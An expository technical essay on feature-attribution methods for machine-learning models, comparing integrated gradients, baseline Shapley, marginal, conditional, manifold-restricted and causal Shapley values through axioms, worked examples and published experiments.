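A path method adds up slope times change along a path from the baseline to the input. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues stated that only path methods satisfy four axioms: completeness, linearity, Sensitivity(b), and implementation invariance, which requires equal scores for networks with equal outputs. They took this result from Eric Friedman's theorem about sharing costs. In that setting, more demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share, but neither condition holds for machine-learning models in general.

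*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the claim is false if it refers to the paths in Friedman's theorem, which are monotone, meaning that each feature only moves towards its actual value. The four axioms also allow paths that double back. Take f = x1·x2, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), and suppose the path raises x1 to 1, raises x2 to 1, lowers x1 to 0, lowers x2 to 0, and then raises x1 and then x2 back to 1. The output rises to 1 when x2 first goes up, falls to 0 when x1 goes down, and rises to 1 again at the last step, so x2 gets 2 and x1 gets −1. The total is correct and all four axioms hold, but x1 has a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output.

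Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity to exclude such cases. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls on any monotone path from the baseline to the input. By the corrected theorem, a method for smooth functions satisfies completeness, linearity, Sensitivity(b) and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is a weighted average of monotone path methods. An extension covers ReLU networks, with a condition that keeps the paths from running along kinks. Integrated gradients uses one path, and Baseline Shapley averages over n! paths, one for each order of the features.

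Sundararajan and colleagues relied on symmetry to single out the straight line. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that are interchangeable in f and have equal baseline values and equal actual values. For f = x1·x2 between (0, 0) and (1, 1), Lerma and Lucas picture the score of x1 as the area under the path and the score of x2 as the area above it, so a path that runs below the diagonal gives them unequal scores. However, the axiom does not apply if the features have different values. Lerma and Lucas constructed a method that takes a straight line when the values match and a curve when they don't, so symmetry is not enough to single out the straight line.

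Lundstrom and Razaviyayn closed this gap with affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when a feature's units or zero point change, as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. We can then rescale every feature that changes so that its baseline value is 0 and its actual value is 1. These features now have equal values, so symmetry requires them to move together along the diagonal. Undoing the rescaling turns the diagonal into a straight line from x′ to x. Integrated gradients is therefore the only method based on a single monotone path that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

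### Two complete answers for the same function

Baseline Shapley also satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance. The theorem about the straight line doesn't exclude it, because Baseline Shapley isn't a single path. The two methods can disagree even when they share a baseline, as in

f = x1·x2²

at (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0). On the straight line both features equal t. The slope for x1 is t², which averages 1/3, and the slope for x2 is 2·t·t, which averages 2/3. So integrated gradients gives (1/3, 2/3). For Baseline Shapley, whichever feature comes first adds nothing and the other adds 1, so each gets ½.

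In general, integrated gradients divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find this fairer than an equal split, which they consider naive if x1 appears to the power of 100 and x2 only once. But the division depends on how we record the data. Suppose x1 is the price of land per square metre and x2 is the side of a square plot, so that f = x1·x2² is the price of the plot. If we record the area z = x2² instead, then f = x1·z, and integrated gradients gives ½ each for the same plot at the same price. Affine scale invariance doesn't prevent this, because squaring is not a change of units. Baseline Shapley gives ½ each in both cases.

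Other examples show what each method gets right, again with baseline (0, 0):

| Function and input | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| x1·x2² at (1, 1) | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1) | 180, 36 | 170, 46 |
| min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| min(x1, x2) at (4, 3) | 0, 3 | 3/2, 3/2 |

The cube comes from Sundararajan and Najmi. Its output depends only on the sum of the features, like the return on money pooled by two investors. Integrated gradients divides the return in the ratio 5 to 1, the same ratio as their investments. This property is called proportionality. Another of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's theorems shows that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies proportionality, linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. They admit, however, that proportionality seems more natural for sharing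 costs than for explaining models.

Sundararajan and Najmi argue for Baseline Shapley using a different axiom, demand monotonicity. If the output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature should never lower its score. Integrated gradients violates this axiom, as the last two rows of the table show. When x1 rises from 1 to 4 with x2 fixed at 3, the minimum rises from 1 to 3, but the score of x1 falls from 1 to 0.

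No method can satisfy both sets of axioms, because the first set permits only integrated gradients, which violates demand monotonicity. A uniqueness theorem is therefore only as persuasive as its least obvious axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, write that preferring one answer to the other for min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) seems "somewhat subjective".

### What changes with the baseline

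Even with a fixed method, the attribution scores depend on the baseline. The table compares the loan applicant, who has an income of 1, a score of 5 and two years in the job, with three baselines. Integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley give the same attributions in every row.

| Baseline (income, years) | Baseline output | Difference to explain | Income | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty file (0, 0) | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
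| Same income, new job (1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Higher income, shorter service (2, 1) | 8 | −3 | −4.5 | 1.5 |

The model and the applicant are the same in all three rows, but income accounts for most of the applicant's points in the first, none in the second, and a large loss in the third. In the third row, the applicant earns less than the person in the baseline, which subtracts 4.5 points, and has been in the job longer, which adds 1.5.

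Income gets a score of zero in the second row because its value is the same in the input and the baseline. Every monotone path method gives such a feature zero, because the feature doesn't change along the path. In integrated gradients, the factor xi − x′i is zero, and in Baseline Shapley, switching the feature to its actual value changes nothing. The model's output still depends on income, with a slope of 5. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest matching an applicant's age in the baseline, which guarantees by the same rule that age gets no share.

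With images, the same rule gives every black pixel a score of zero if the baseline is entirely black, even when the network recognises a blackbird by its colour, as Lundstrom and colleagues point out. An all-white baseline would cause the same problem for white pixels. One remedy is to average the scores from a black and a white baseline.

### Choosing what to compare with

This dependence makes the scores look arbitrary to critics, but defenders reply that any question about causes needs a contrast. "Why did this applicant score 5?" is incomplete until we add "rather than 0" or "rather than 8, like that other applicant". Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that it makes sense to ask how far an input is responsible for an output only after we specify what the input would have been instead. Higgs and colleagues count an explicit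 baseline as an advantage because it makes the question clear.

I think that reply rebuts the charge of arbitrariness, but it requires the user to know which contrast is of interest.

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits, they use an all-zero image, which matches the background. For DNA, they use either the typical frequencies of the four letters or an average over shuffled copies of the sequence.

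Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. A near-zero output alone is not enough, because a picture of a microscope, slightly altered to fool the network, can score zero for "elephant". If that picture were the baseline, the attribution for an image of an elephant would partly reflect the microscope.

Weather and similar systems have no neutral state. Higgs and colleagues write that, depending on the aim, a reasonable baseline for them could be the average for the time of year, a reference forecast or another run of the same forecast. They warn that an average over all states may be a state that never occurs.

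*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains a network that looks for tumours in microscope slides of tissue. For a slide with a tumour, it uses patches from tumour-free slides as the baseline, so the scores are meant to explain why the network found a tumour rather than healthy tissue. The paper rejects an all-zero baseline because zero may have an unintended meaning in the network's internal coding of the patches. It also rejects an average over the dataset because the average tends to resemble the more common class.

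Another approach is to average over many baselines. Expected gradients, one of the methods reviewed in *FRInGe* (2026), averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the data, so the scores add up to f(x) minus the average baseline output. This reduces the dependence on any one baseline, but it also combines answers to different questions. Averaging the three rows of the loan table gives years in the job 1.5 points. Income gets about −0.17, because its large gain and large loss nearly cancel.

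The choice of baseline can change both an attribution method's score and its lead over other methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored methods on 500 photographs by how quickly the prediction rises when the top-ranked pixels appear and falls when they disappear. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with the default all-zero baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The paper's own method, which follows a different path, led by 0.19 with the all-zero baseline but by only 0.01 with the blurred one.

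Deletion tests can't settle which baseline is right, however, because they already use one to replace the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that the choice of baseline can decide which method scores best, even for a linear model. If zero replaces a feature with weight w and value x, the output falls by w·x, which is slope times input. Slope times input and integrated gradients therefore get the best possible score. If random noise replaces the feature, the drop is different, and different methods score best.

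### A comparison with known effects

In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Niklas Koenen and Marvin Wright avoided this circle by generating data from a known formula:

Y = β0 + β1·g(X1) + … + βp·g(Xp) + noise

In some runs, the function g was a straight line, a line with bends or a function with jumps. Other runs used categorical features. The study trained networks on the data and computed attributions for 1,000 test cases. It then measured the correlation between each feature's scores and its true effects, β·g(X), and repeated each setting 200 times.

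Correlation suits this purpose because constant shifts don't affect it. In a formula without interactions, changing the baseline shifts all of a feature's scores by the same amount. For example, if a feature has a coefficient of 1 and an average of 2, a value of 3 gets a score of 3 against a zero baseline and 1 against the average.

Koenen and Wright sorted the methods into four groups by what they estimate:

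| Group | Examples | Baseline | Match with the known effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-sensitive | Gradient, SmoothGrad | None | Around zero for continuous features, often negative for categorical ones |
| Fixed-reference | Slope times input, relevance propagation | Usually zero, implicit | Mostly good for linear effects, weaker and less stable for others |
| Reference-based | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | One chosen input | High in all settings with the average as baseline |
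| Shapley-based | Expected gradients, DeepSHAP | Many inputs from the data | High in all settings, and best for weak and medium effects |

Within the fixed-reference group, a version of relevance propagation that weights positive and negative evidence differently did little better than guessing on non-linear effects. DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP did especially well with the RevealCancel rule. With a zero baseline, results got worse when the features weren't centred on zero. Using the average as the baseline fixed this. When the features were centred, most methods outside the prediction-sensitive group agreed. Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement between methods.

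The gradient did much better in another experiment, which tested whether the size of each method's scores distinguished the 10 features that affected the outcome from the 10 that didn't. For linear effects and categorical features, the gradient separated them almost perfectly, even with little training data. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with a single baseline were clearly worse, partly because they give an important feature a score near zero whenever its value is close to the baseline. The Shapley-based methods were the most reliable outside the prediction-sensitive group, but they beat the gradient only for non-linear effects with plenty of training data.

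The simulations included no interactions and no correlated features. Without interactions, a feature's slope depends only on its own value, so every monotone path gives it the same score, β·g(x) − β·g(x′). Integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley would therefore agree exactly on a network that had learned the formula perfectly. The high correlations are good evidence that both kinds of method recover separate effects, but they don't show whether (1/3, 2/3) or (1/2, 1/2) is the better split for x1·x2².

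## Removing a feature: setting model inputs or conditioning on the data

To calculate a Shapley value, we need the model's output when only some features count as present, but most models can't run with inputs missing. Baseline Shapley replaces the missing values with values from one reference input. To compare a loan applicant with applicants in general, we can instead use other applicants' values, run the model many times and average the outputs. The result depends on which applicants we use.

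If any applicant can supply them, the value function is the marginal expectation

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

where x_S stands for the actual values of the features in S, X_rest for a random applicant's values of the other features, and E for the average. If only applicants who match the actual values in S can supply them, the value function is the conditional expectation

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

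Suppose that half of the bank's applicants have an income of 1 and two years in the job, and the other half have an income of 2 and four years. With f = 3·x1 + x1·x2, their scores are 5 and 14, which average 9.5. To explain the score of 5, we need v for income alone. The marginal expectation combines an income of 1 with either two or four years, which gives scores of 5 and 7 and an average of 6. The conditional expectation uses only applicants with an income of 1, who all have two years in the job, so it is 5.

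The Shapley values are −3 for income and −1.5 for years using the marginal expectation, and −2.25 for each using the conditional expectation. Both pairs add up to 5 − 9.5 = −4.5, because both value functions equal the average output when no feature is present and f(x) when all are.

The two kinds of score agree if the features are independent, as Sundararajan and Najmi prove, and differ more as correlation grows. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the example f = x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 at (1, 1, 1), where the features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If they are independent, both methods give (1, 2, 3). If x2 and x3 have a correlation of 0.8, the marginal scores stay the same but the conditional scores become (1, 2.4, 2.6).

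Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the region where realistic inputs lie. In the loan example, an income of 1 with four years in the job is off the manifold because no applicant has that combination.

### The argument for setting inputs by hand

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, a popular method and software package for Shapley values, in 2017. They defined v by the conditional expectation. Because this is hard to compute, they assumed that the features are independent and approximated it by the marginal expectation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal expectation is the right quantity, and that trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation is a mistake.

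They begin by separating an applicant's real features from the numbers the program receives. The two normally match, but a bank employee could type in a different income.

We can then treat these numbers as causes of the program's output, regardless of what causes what in the world. In medical diagnosis, for example, the disease causes the symptoms, but the symptoms entered into a program still cause its output.

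Now suppose we set the inputs in S by hand. This is a model-input intervention, so the remaining inputs keep the distribution they had before, including any correlations among themselves. In Pearl's notation, with Y for the program's output,

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

which is the marginal expectation. The conditional expectation describes observing these values instead of setting them. For the effect of a real-world intervention, we would need a value function built on a causal graph of the world.

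Janzing and colleagues say that all of these ideas were at least implicit in an earlier paper, Datta, Sen and Zick's *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016). That paper describes a moving company that uses software to choose whom to hire. The inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated. The software approves 20% of women. If an analyst replaces each woman's recorded gender with a random value, the number of women approved stays the same. If the analyst randomizes lifting ability instead, women's hiring rises by 20%. The software therefore relies on lifting ability and not on gender, although its decisions correlate with both.

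Datta and colleagues draw each replaced feature separately, whereas Janzing and colleagues draw the missing features together from the same person. This choice can change the amount to be explained. If f = x1·x2 and the data consist of equal numbers of (0, 0) and (1, 1), the average output is ½ when we draw the two features together. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that it is ¼ when we draw them separately.

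### A feature that copies another

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the dispute with the function f(x1, x2) = x1, which ignores x2. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x2 always equals x1. We want to explain the output of 1 at (1, 1).

| Features present | Conditional v | Marginal v |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Scores for x1, x2** | **¼, ¼** | **½, 0** |

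The two columns differ only in the row for x2. If we observe that x2 is 1, we know x1 is 1 too, so we expect an output of 1. If we instead set x2 to 1, x1 is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

Shapley's dummy condition requires a score of zero only for a feature that never changes the value function v. Under conditioning, x2 changes v from ½ to 1 when it is the first feature present, so its score of ¼ is consistent with the condition even though the model f ignores x2.

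A feature's conditional score can also fall when a change in the feature raises the output. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example f = 100·x + y, on data with equal numbers of (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y from 0 to 1 always raises the output by 1. Yet at x = 1, this change lowers the conditional score of y from about 16 to about −8. In this data x can be 0 only if y is 1, so observing y = 1 lowers the expected value of x, whose coefficient is 100 times that of y. The marginal score of y rises by exactly 1, from −⅔ to ⅓.

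Janzing and colleagues add experiments with linear models, where marginal scores came much closer to the correct attributions than conditional ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they define the correct attribution as the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average, which for a linear model equals the marginal Shapley value by algebra. Someone who prefers conditional scores would reject that definition.

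### Seven ignored features

The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. They used Lasso, a training method that sets many weights to exactly zero. Of ten features, the model kept only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditioning still gave non-zero scores to the seven features the model ignored, including age and sex. Baseline Shapley gave all seven a score of zero. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude from the conditional scores that the model uses a forbidden feature.

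Sundararajan and Najmi estimated the conditional expectation by averaging over patients in the data whose values match exactly, which may account for some of this credit. If each of a patient's values is unique, any one feature picks out that patient alone, so every non-empty set of features has the same v and all ten features tie. A tiny amount of noise in the data would cause this. Sundararajan and Najmi also tried matching patients within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, but the scores changed with the tolerance. Better estimation wouldn't remove the disagreement altogether, because it also arises with the copied feature, whose distribution is known exactly.

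Better estimation is also difficult. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that with d features there are 2^d sets to condition on, each with its own distribution. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, proposed training a second network to predict the model's output from incomplete inputs. But Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, proved that the best possible fit to the training data gives the same answer as exact matching, and so has the same faults. A less flexible network can avoid this, but it is then unclear how close its answer is to the true conditional expectation.

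### The case for conditioning

Computing the marginal expectation can require running the model on impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, where the third is the product of the first two. If the first two are 2 and 3, the third must be 6. To treat the third as absent, the marginal method replaces it with values from other rows, such as −1 or 4. Such a combination does not appear in the training data, so the model's output there shows how it extrapolates, not what it learned. With images of handwritten digits, the method combines some pixels of one digit with the remaining pixels of another.

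Frye and colleagues consider this the clearest reason to avoid marginal scores. Neural networks often behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs, and good performance on test data doesn't constrain what they do elsewhere. The copied feature shows how much this can matter. Let

f = 10·x1 − 9·x2

This function equals x1 whenever x1 = x2, which is always true in the data. At (1, 1) it outputs 1, like the simpler function, but its marginal scores are (5, −4.5) instead of (½, 0). The conditional scores are (¼, ¼) for both functions.

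Lin, Covert and Lee generalized this in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023). If we alter a model, the conditional v(S) can change by no more than the largest change in the model's output on realistic inputs. For the marginal v(S), the limit is the largest change on any input, realistic or not. But conditional scores can be less stable when the input being explained changes slightly, because a small change in one feature may greatly change which values of the other features are likely.

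Frye and colleagues also tested both methods on a task with a known answer. Each row of their data has 20 features, which are normally all noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the 1% of rows that are outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. They trained a standard outlier detector, which found these rows with 100% accuracy, and counted an explanation as correct if the first five features got the five largest scores. The marginal scores failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two-thirds when there was the most. The conditional scores failed far less often.

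The marginal method did badly because it creates its own outliers. When it fills the gaps in a row of ones with readings from a row of zeros, the detector reacts to the mixture, even if the five faulty readings are absent. Someone who asks why a row is unusual wants it compared with ordinary rows, not with these mixtures, even if the scores correctly describe how the detector reacts to the mixtures.

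In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken each of ten other drugs. They then trained a new model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and used the Shapley formula to calculate how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the original model's conditional scores, averaged over the data. Conditional scores therefore show which features are useful for predicting the outcome, at least when the model is good. If the model predicts the true probabilities perfectly, the conditional v(S) is the probability of the outcome given the features in S, so the scores are informative about the data but no longer depend on how the model uses its inputs.

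### Reliance on a sensitive feature

A model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs can also make it look fairer than it is. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Slack and others of models that discriminate among real people but behave differently on the unrealistic inputs that marginal methods generate. The explanations these methods produce therefore show no discrimination.

Frye and colleagues showed a related effect with US census data. They trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the sex input. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the data. Its marginal score for sex, averaged over the data, was zero, but the conditional scores of the two networks were similar. If other features reveal a person's sex, a network can reproduce nearly all of its old decisions without using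 the sex input.

In the first case, the model does use the sensitive feature for real people, so marginal scores that show no reliance on it are wrong about how the model treats those people. In the second, a marginal score of zero is correct about the inputs, but someone who reads it as proof of fairness will miss the indirect route.

The indirect route isn't always discrimination, though. Datta and colleagues note that a moving company may have a legal defence if it selects on lifting ability, which the job requires, but not if it selects on gender. Marginal scores can distinguish these two cases, but conditional scores would give gender some of the credit in both, because gender carries information about lifting ability.

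A feature can receive a conditional score even if it was never a model input. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index, which was not an input, to the features to explain, it received substantial conditional scores and the scores of the other features shrank. They see this as a possible way to detect bias against a group when a model has no direct access to group membership, but add that simpler methods, such as checking which inputs correlate with group membership, can also detect it.

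### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that neither value function is right in general. Marginal scores are "true to the model" because they reflect what a particular function does with its inputs, while conditional scores are "true to the data" because they reflect how the features are related in the world. The choice should depend on which of these the user wants to understand.

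To illustrate explaining the model, they trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by either marginal or conditional scores, then reset up to ten features to their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. As with Janzing's experiments, the result follows from algebra. Logistic regression adds up weighted features to get the log odds of default, and the marginal score is exactly how much the log odds fall when a feature moves to its average, so no other ranking could lower the predicted risk more. The test does show that conditional scores can mislead someone who wants to change the model's output, by directing attention to features that have little or no effect on it. But the test only changes the model's inputs, and an applicant who actually pays off a debt may change several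 features at once.

Their example of conditioning on the data comes from cancer research. They took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes, plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model and ranked the genes by their average scores under each method. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes. Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and give the rest a weight of zero, so a gene with zero weight may still be a true cause. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would want to include it.

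However, the marginal ranking did about as well when the researchers replaced Lasso with elastic net, a training method that spreads weight across correlated features. Training this model took seconds, while preparing to compute the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop. Part of the apparent advantage of conditioning therefore came from compensating for an unsuitable model. Marginal scores can also help with questions about the data if the model itself reflects the correlations.

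### What would count as a counterexample

The dispute has lasted because each side judges attributions by a rule the other rejects. Supporters of the marginal expectation require a score of zero for any input the function ignores, so they regard the copied feature and the diabetes model as counterexamples to conditioning. Supporters of the conditional expectation require equal scores for any two models that agree on all realistic inputs. Their counterexamples are functions like 10·x1 − 9·x2, whose marginal scores differ from those of x1 even though nobody could tell the two functions apart using the data.

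No method that satisfies completeness can follow both rules. Take the functions f = x1 and g = x2, where x2 is still a copy of x1. At (1, 1), completeness requires each function's scores to sum to ½. The first rule then requires scores of (½, 0) for f and (0, ½) for g. But f and g agree on all realistic inputs, so the second rule requires their scores to be the same.

Each side can also dismiss the other's examples. Supporters of conditioning can argue that x2 should get its ¼ because anyone who knows x2 can predict the output. The large scores for 10·x1 − 9·x2 are justified, according to supporters of marginal scores, because the function would output 10 if someone entered (1, 0).

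The more awkward cases for each side are those that cause trouble by its own standards. The marginal side wants to know how the model works, so it should worry about models that use a sensitive feature for every real person even though the feature gets a low score. The conditional side wants to know how much information a feature carries, but its answer depends on which other features are listed. In the example f = x1, the score of x1 is ½ if it is the only feature, ¼ if we also list one copy of it, and 1/6 if we list two, although the function and the information in x1 stay the same. As Kumar and colleagues point out, two fairness audits of the same function could therefore produce different scores just because one listed a redundant feature.

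Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22" and advise against Shapley values except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. This advice is stricter than the evidence requires. The problems they identify rule out a single all-purpose score, but an auditor can still use marginal scores to find out which inputs a program responds to, and conditional scores to find out whether its outputs vary with a person's sex.

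### Methods that stay near the data

Some researchers have looked for a value function between the two. Yeh and colleagues fill the gaps from a baseline x′ but multiply the output by the probability density p of the resulting input:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest) · p(x_S, x′_rest)

An unrealistic combination of feature values has a density near zero, so the model's output there hardly counts. Yeh and colleagues prove that this value function is the only one that satisfies their axioms, which include resistance to changes in the model where data are rare. They also show that even exact conditional expectations lack this resistance.

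The drawback is that the scores now explain f·p, not f. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) gives an example. Let x1 and x2 be independent standard normal variables, and let f = exp(x1²/2). The density p is proportional to exp(−x1²/2)·exp(−x2²/2), so x1 cancels in the product f·p. The method therefore gives x1 a score of zero, although x1 is the only feature that f uses.

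Taufiq and colleagues' own method, ManifoldShap, sets the features in S by hand and then discards any combination outside a chosen region Z of realistic inputs:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z]

A larger Z brings the scores closer to those from pure intervention, and a smaller Z makes them depend less on how the model behaves on unusual inputs.

One test of the method used two features, x1 and x2, with a correlation of 0.85, and a function equal to x1. A second function matched the first on a region containing about 99.9% of the data but added 5·x2 elsewhere. The table shows how often each method ranked x2 above x1 in 500 cases.

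| Method | Original function | Altered function |
|---|---|---|
| Intervening, no restriction | 0% | more than 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |
| Conditioning | more than 30% | more than ManifoldShap |

ManifoldShap did a little worse than unrestricted intervention when tested on the original function, but much better on the altered one. The researchers also tested a classifier for criminal defendants that used only race on realistic inputs, and only irrelevant features correlated with race on unrealistic ones. Marginal and conditional scores both ranked an irrelevant feature first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an irrelevant feature first.

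These results are good for moderate correlations, but no compromise resolves the conflict between the two rules. When one feature is a perfect copy of another, the only realistic inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). If Z contains only these, ManifoldShap discards every mixture and gives (¼, ¼), the same as conditioning.

### What software and recent papers do

In practice, the choice often depends on a default setting. SHAP's documentation for tree-based models, which cites Janzing and colleagues, describes an "auto" option, the default since version 0.47. With this option, the software computes marginal scores if the user supplies a background dataset. Otherwise it uses a "path-dependent" method, which needs no extra data. This method follows the branches of each tree and, where a split involves an absent feature, averages the branches' results, weighted by how many training examples went down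 each branch. The shapiq package uses the path-dependent method for trees unless the user asks for the interventional one.

Researchers disagree about what the path-dependent method estimates. Kumar and colleagues class it as conditional, while Frye and colleagues found that its scores roughly followed the marginal ones in the LSD experiment and concluded that it isn't a conditional method. A tree for f = x1, for example, splits only on x1 and contains no information about x2, so the path-dependent scores are (½, 0) even if x2 is a perfect copy of x1. Two people who explain the same trees with the same package may therefore get different kinds of score if only one of them supplies a background dataset.

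Papers from 2026 also follow different conventions. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as "standard" and sets aside the marginal one. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) uses conditional scores but shows marginal ones for comparison. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (September 2026) starts from the conditional expectation, whereas *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (September 2026) uses the marginal one and notes that the conditional one requires estimating high-dimensional conditional distributions. Sarpong and Commey call for studies to report such assumptions along with the scores.

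## Importance as effect in the world: using causal relations among features

Suppose a bank's model scores people on education and income. An employee can change the education entry in a file without changing the income, but finishing a degree usually raises a person's income too. Some researchers therefore want attributions to follow the causal relations among features in the world. On this view, education should get credit for raising the score through income, but income should get no credit for being evidence of education.

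The marginal value function ignores relations between features, and the conditional one uses them in both directions. Using them only from cause to effect requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each feature to the features it directly causes.

### Two changes to the Shapley formula

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep Shapley's formula but change the value function to

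v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Janzing and colleagues apply the do-operator to a program's inputs, which gives the marginal expectation. Heskes and colleagues apply it to the real-world features, so setting a feature also changes the features it causes, but not those that cause it.

Half of the loan applicants from before have an income of 1 and two years in the job, and half have an income of 2 and four years. Their average score is 9.5, and we want to explain a score of 5. We assume that length of service determines pay. If we set the years to 2, everyone's income becomes 1 and the expected score is 5. If we set income to 1, the years stay as they were and the expected score is 6. The causal Shapley values are −1.75 for income and −2.75 for years. The marginal values were −3 and −1.5, so accounting for the causal relation makes years, rather than income, the main reason for the low score.

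Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, change the weights instead, so that some orders of arrival count more than others:

φ(i) = Σ w(π) · [v(i and the features before it) − v(the features before i)]

The sum runs over all orders π, and the weights w(π) add up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. To favour root causes, Frye and colleagues give zero weight to any order in which an effect comes before one of its known causes. This gives up Shapley's symmetry condition but keeps the other three. In the loan example, years must come first, so the method attributes the whole −4.5 to years and nothing to income.

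The asymmetric version can use whatever causal knowledge the user has, even if it is incomplete. A user who knows only that age comes before all the other features can put age first and weight the remaining orders equally. However, the asymmetric version still uses the conditional expectation as its value function, which can be a problem when two features have a hidden common cause.

### One model, two arrows

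An example adapted from Heskes and colleagues shows how much the attributions depend on the causal graph. Let f = x2, so the model ignores x1. Both features have mean 0 and the input is (1, 1), so the two attributions must sum to 1.

Suppose first that X2 = X1 + noise. Setting x1 to 1 raises the expected value of x2 to 1, so v({1}) = 1. Setting x2 to 1 also gives an output of 1. Whichever feature is set first is therefore credited with the full 1, and averaging over the two orders gives causal Shapley values of (½, ½). The asymmetric version, with x1 first, gives (1, 0). The marginal scores are (0, 1), because a model-input intervention on x1 does not change the output.

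If X2 instead causes X1, setting x1 no longer affects x2, so v({1}) = 0 and the causal Shapley values become (0, 1). Both cases can produce the same joint distribution. For example, if X1 and the noise in the first case are independent and normal with variance 1, then X1 = ½·X2 + noise, with a noise variance of ½, gives the same distribution.

| Relation between the features | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
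|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 causes X2 | 0, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1, 0 |
| X2 causes X1 | 0, 1 | ½, ½ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| A hidden cause affects both | 0, 1 | ½, ½ | 0, 1 | ½, ½ |
| Each affects the other | 0, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

Heskes and colleagues object to the asymmetric scores in the third row. In that case, changing x1 would not affect x2, yet x1 gets half the credit because it carries information about x2. Combining the asymmetric weights with the causal value function would fix this.

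In the first row, the choice between (½, ½) and (1, 0) is partly a matter of taste. Heskes and colleagues suggest that people tend to credit the root cause when events follow a clear order in time, which favours the asymmetric weights. But with those weights, adding an arrow that has no causal effect can change the scores sharply. Let f be 1 if two independent binary features differ and 0 if they match, with each feature equally likely to be 0 or 1. When f = 1, each feature gets ¼ by symmetry. If we add an arrow of strength zero from x1 to x2, the asymmetric scores become (0, ½), while the causal Shapley values stay the same.

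### Direct and indirect effects

A causal Shapley value is the sum of an average direct effect and an average indirect effect. When a feature joins a set, we first put its actual value into the model and keep the distribution of the absent features fixed. The resulting change in the expected output is the direct effect. We then update that distribution to reflect how the new value affects the absent features, and the further change in the expected output is the indirect effect. We average each effect over all orders in which the features can be added.

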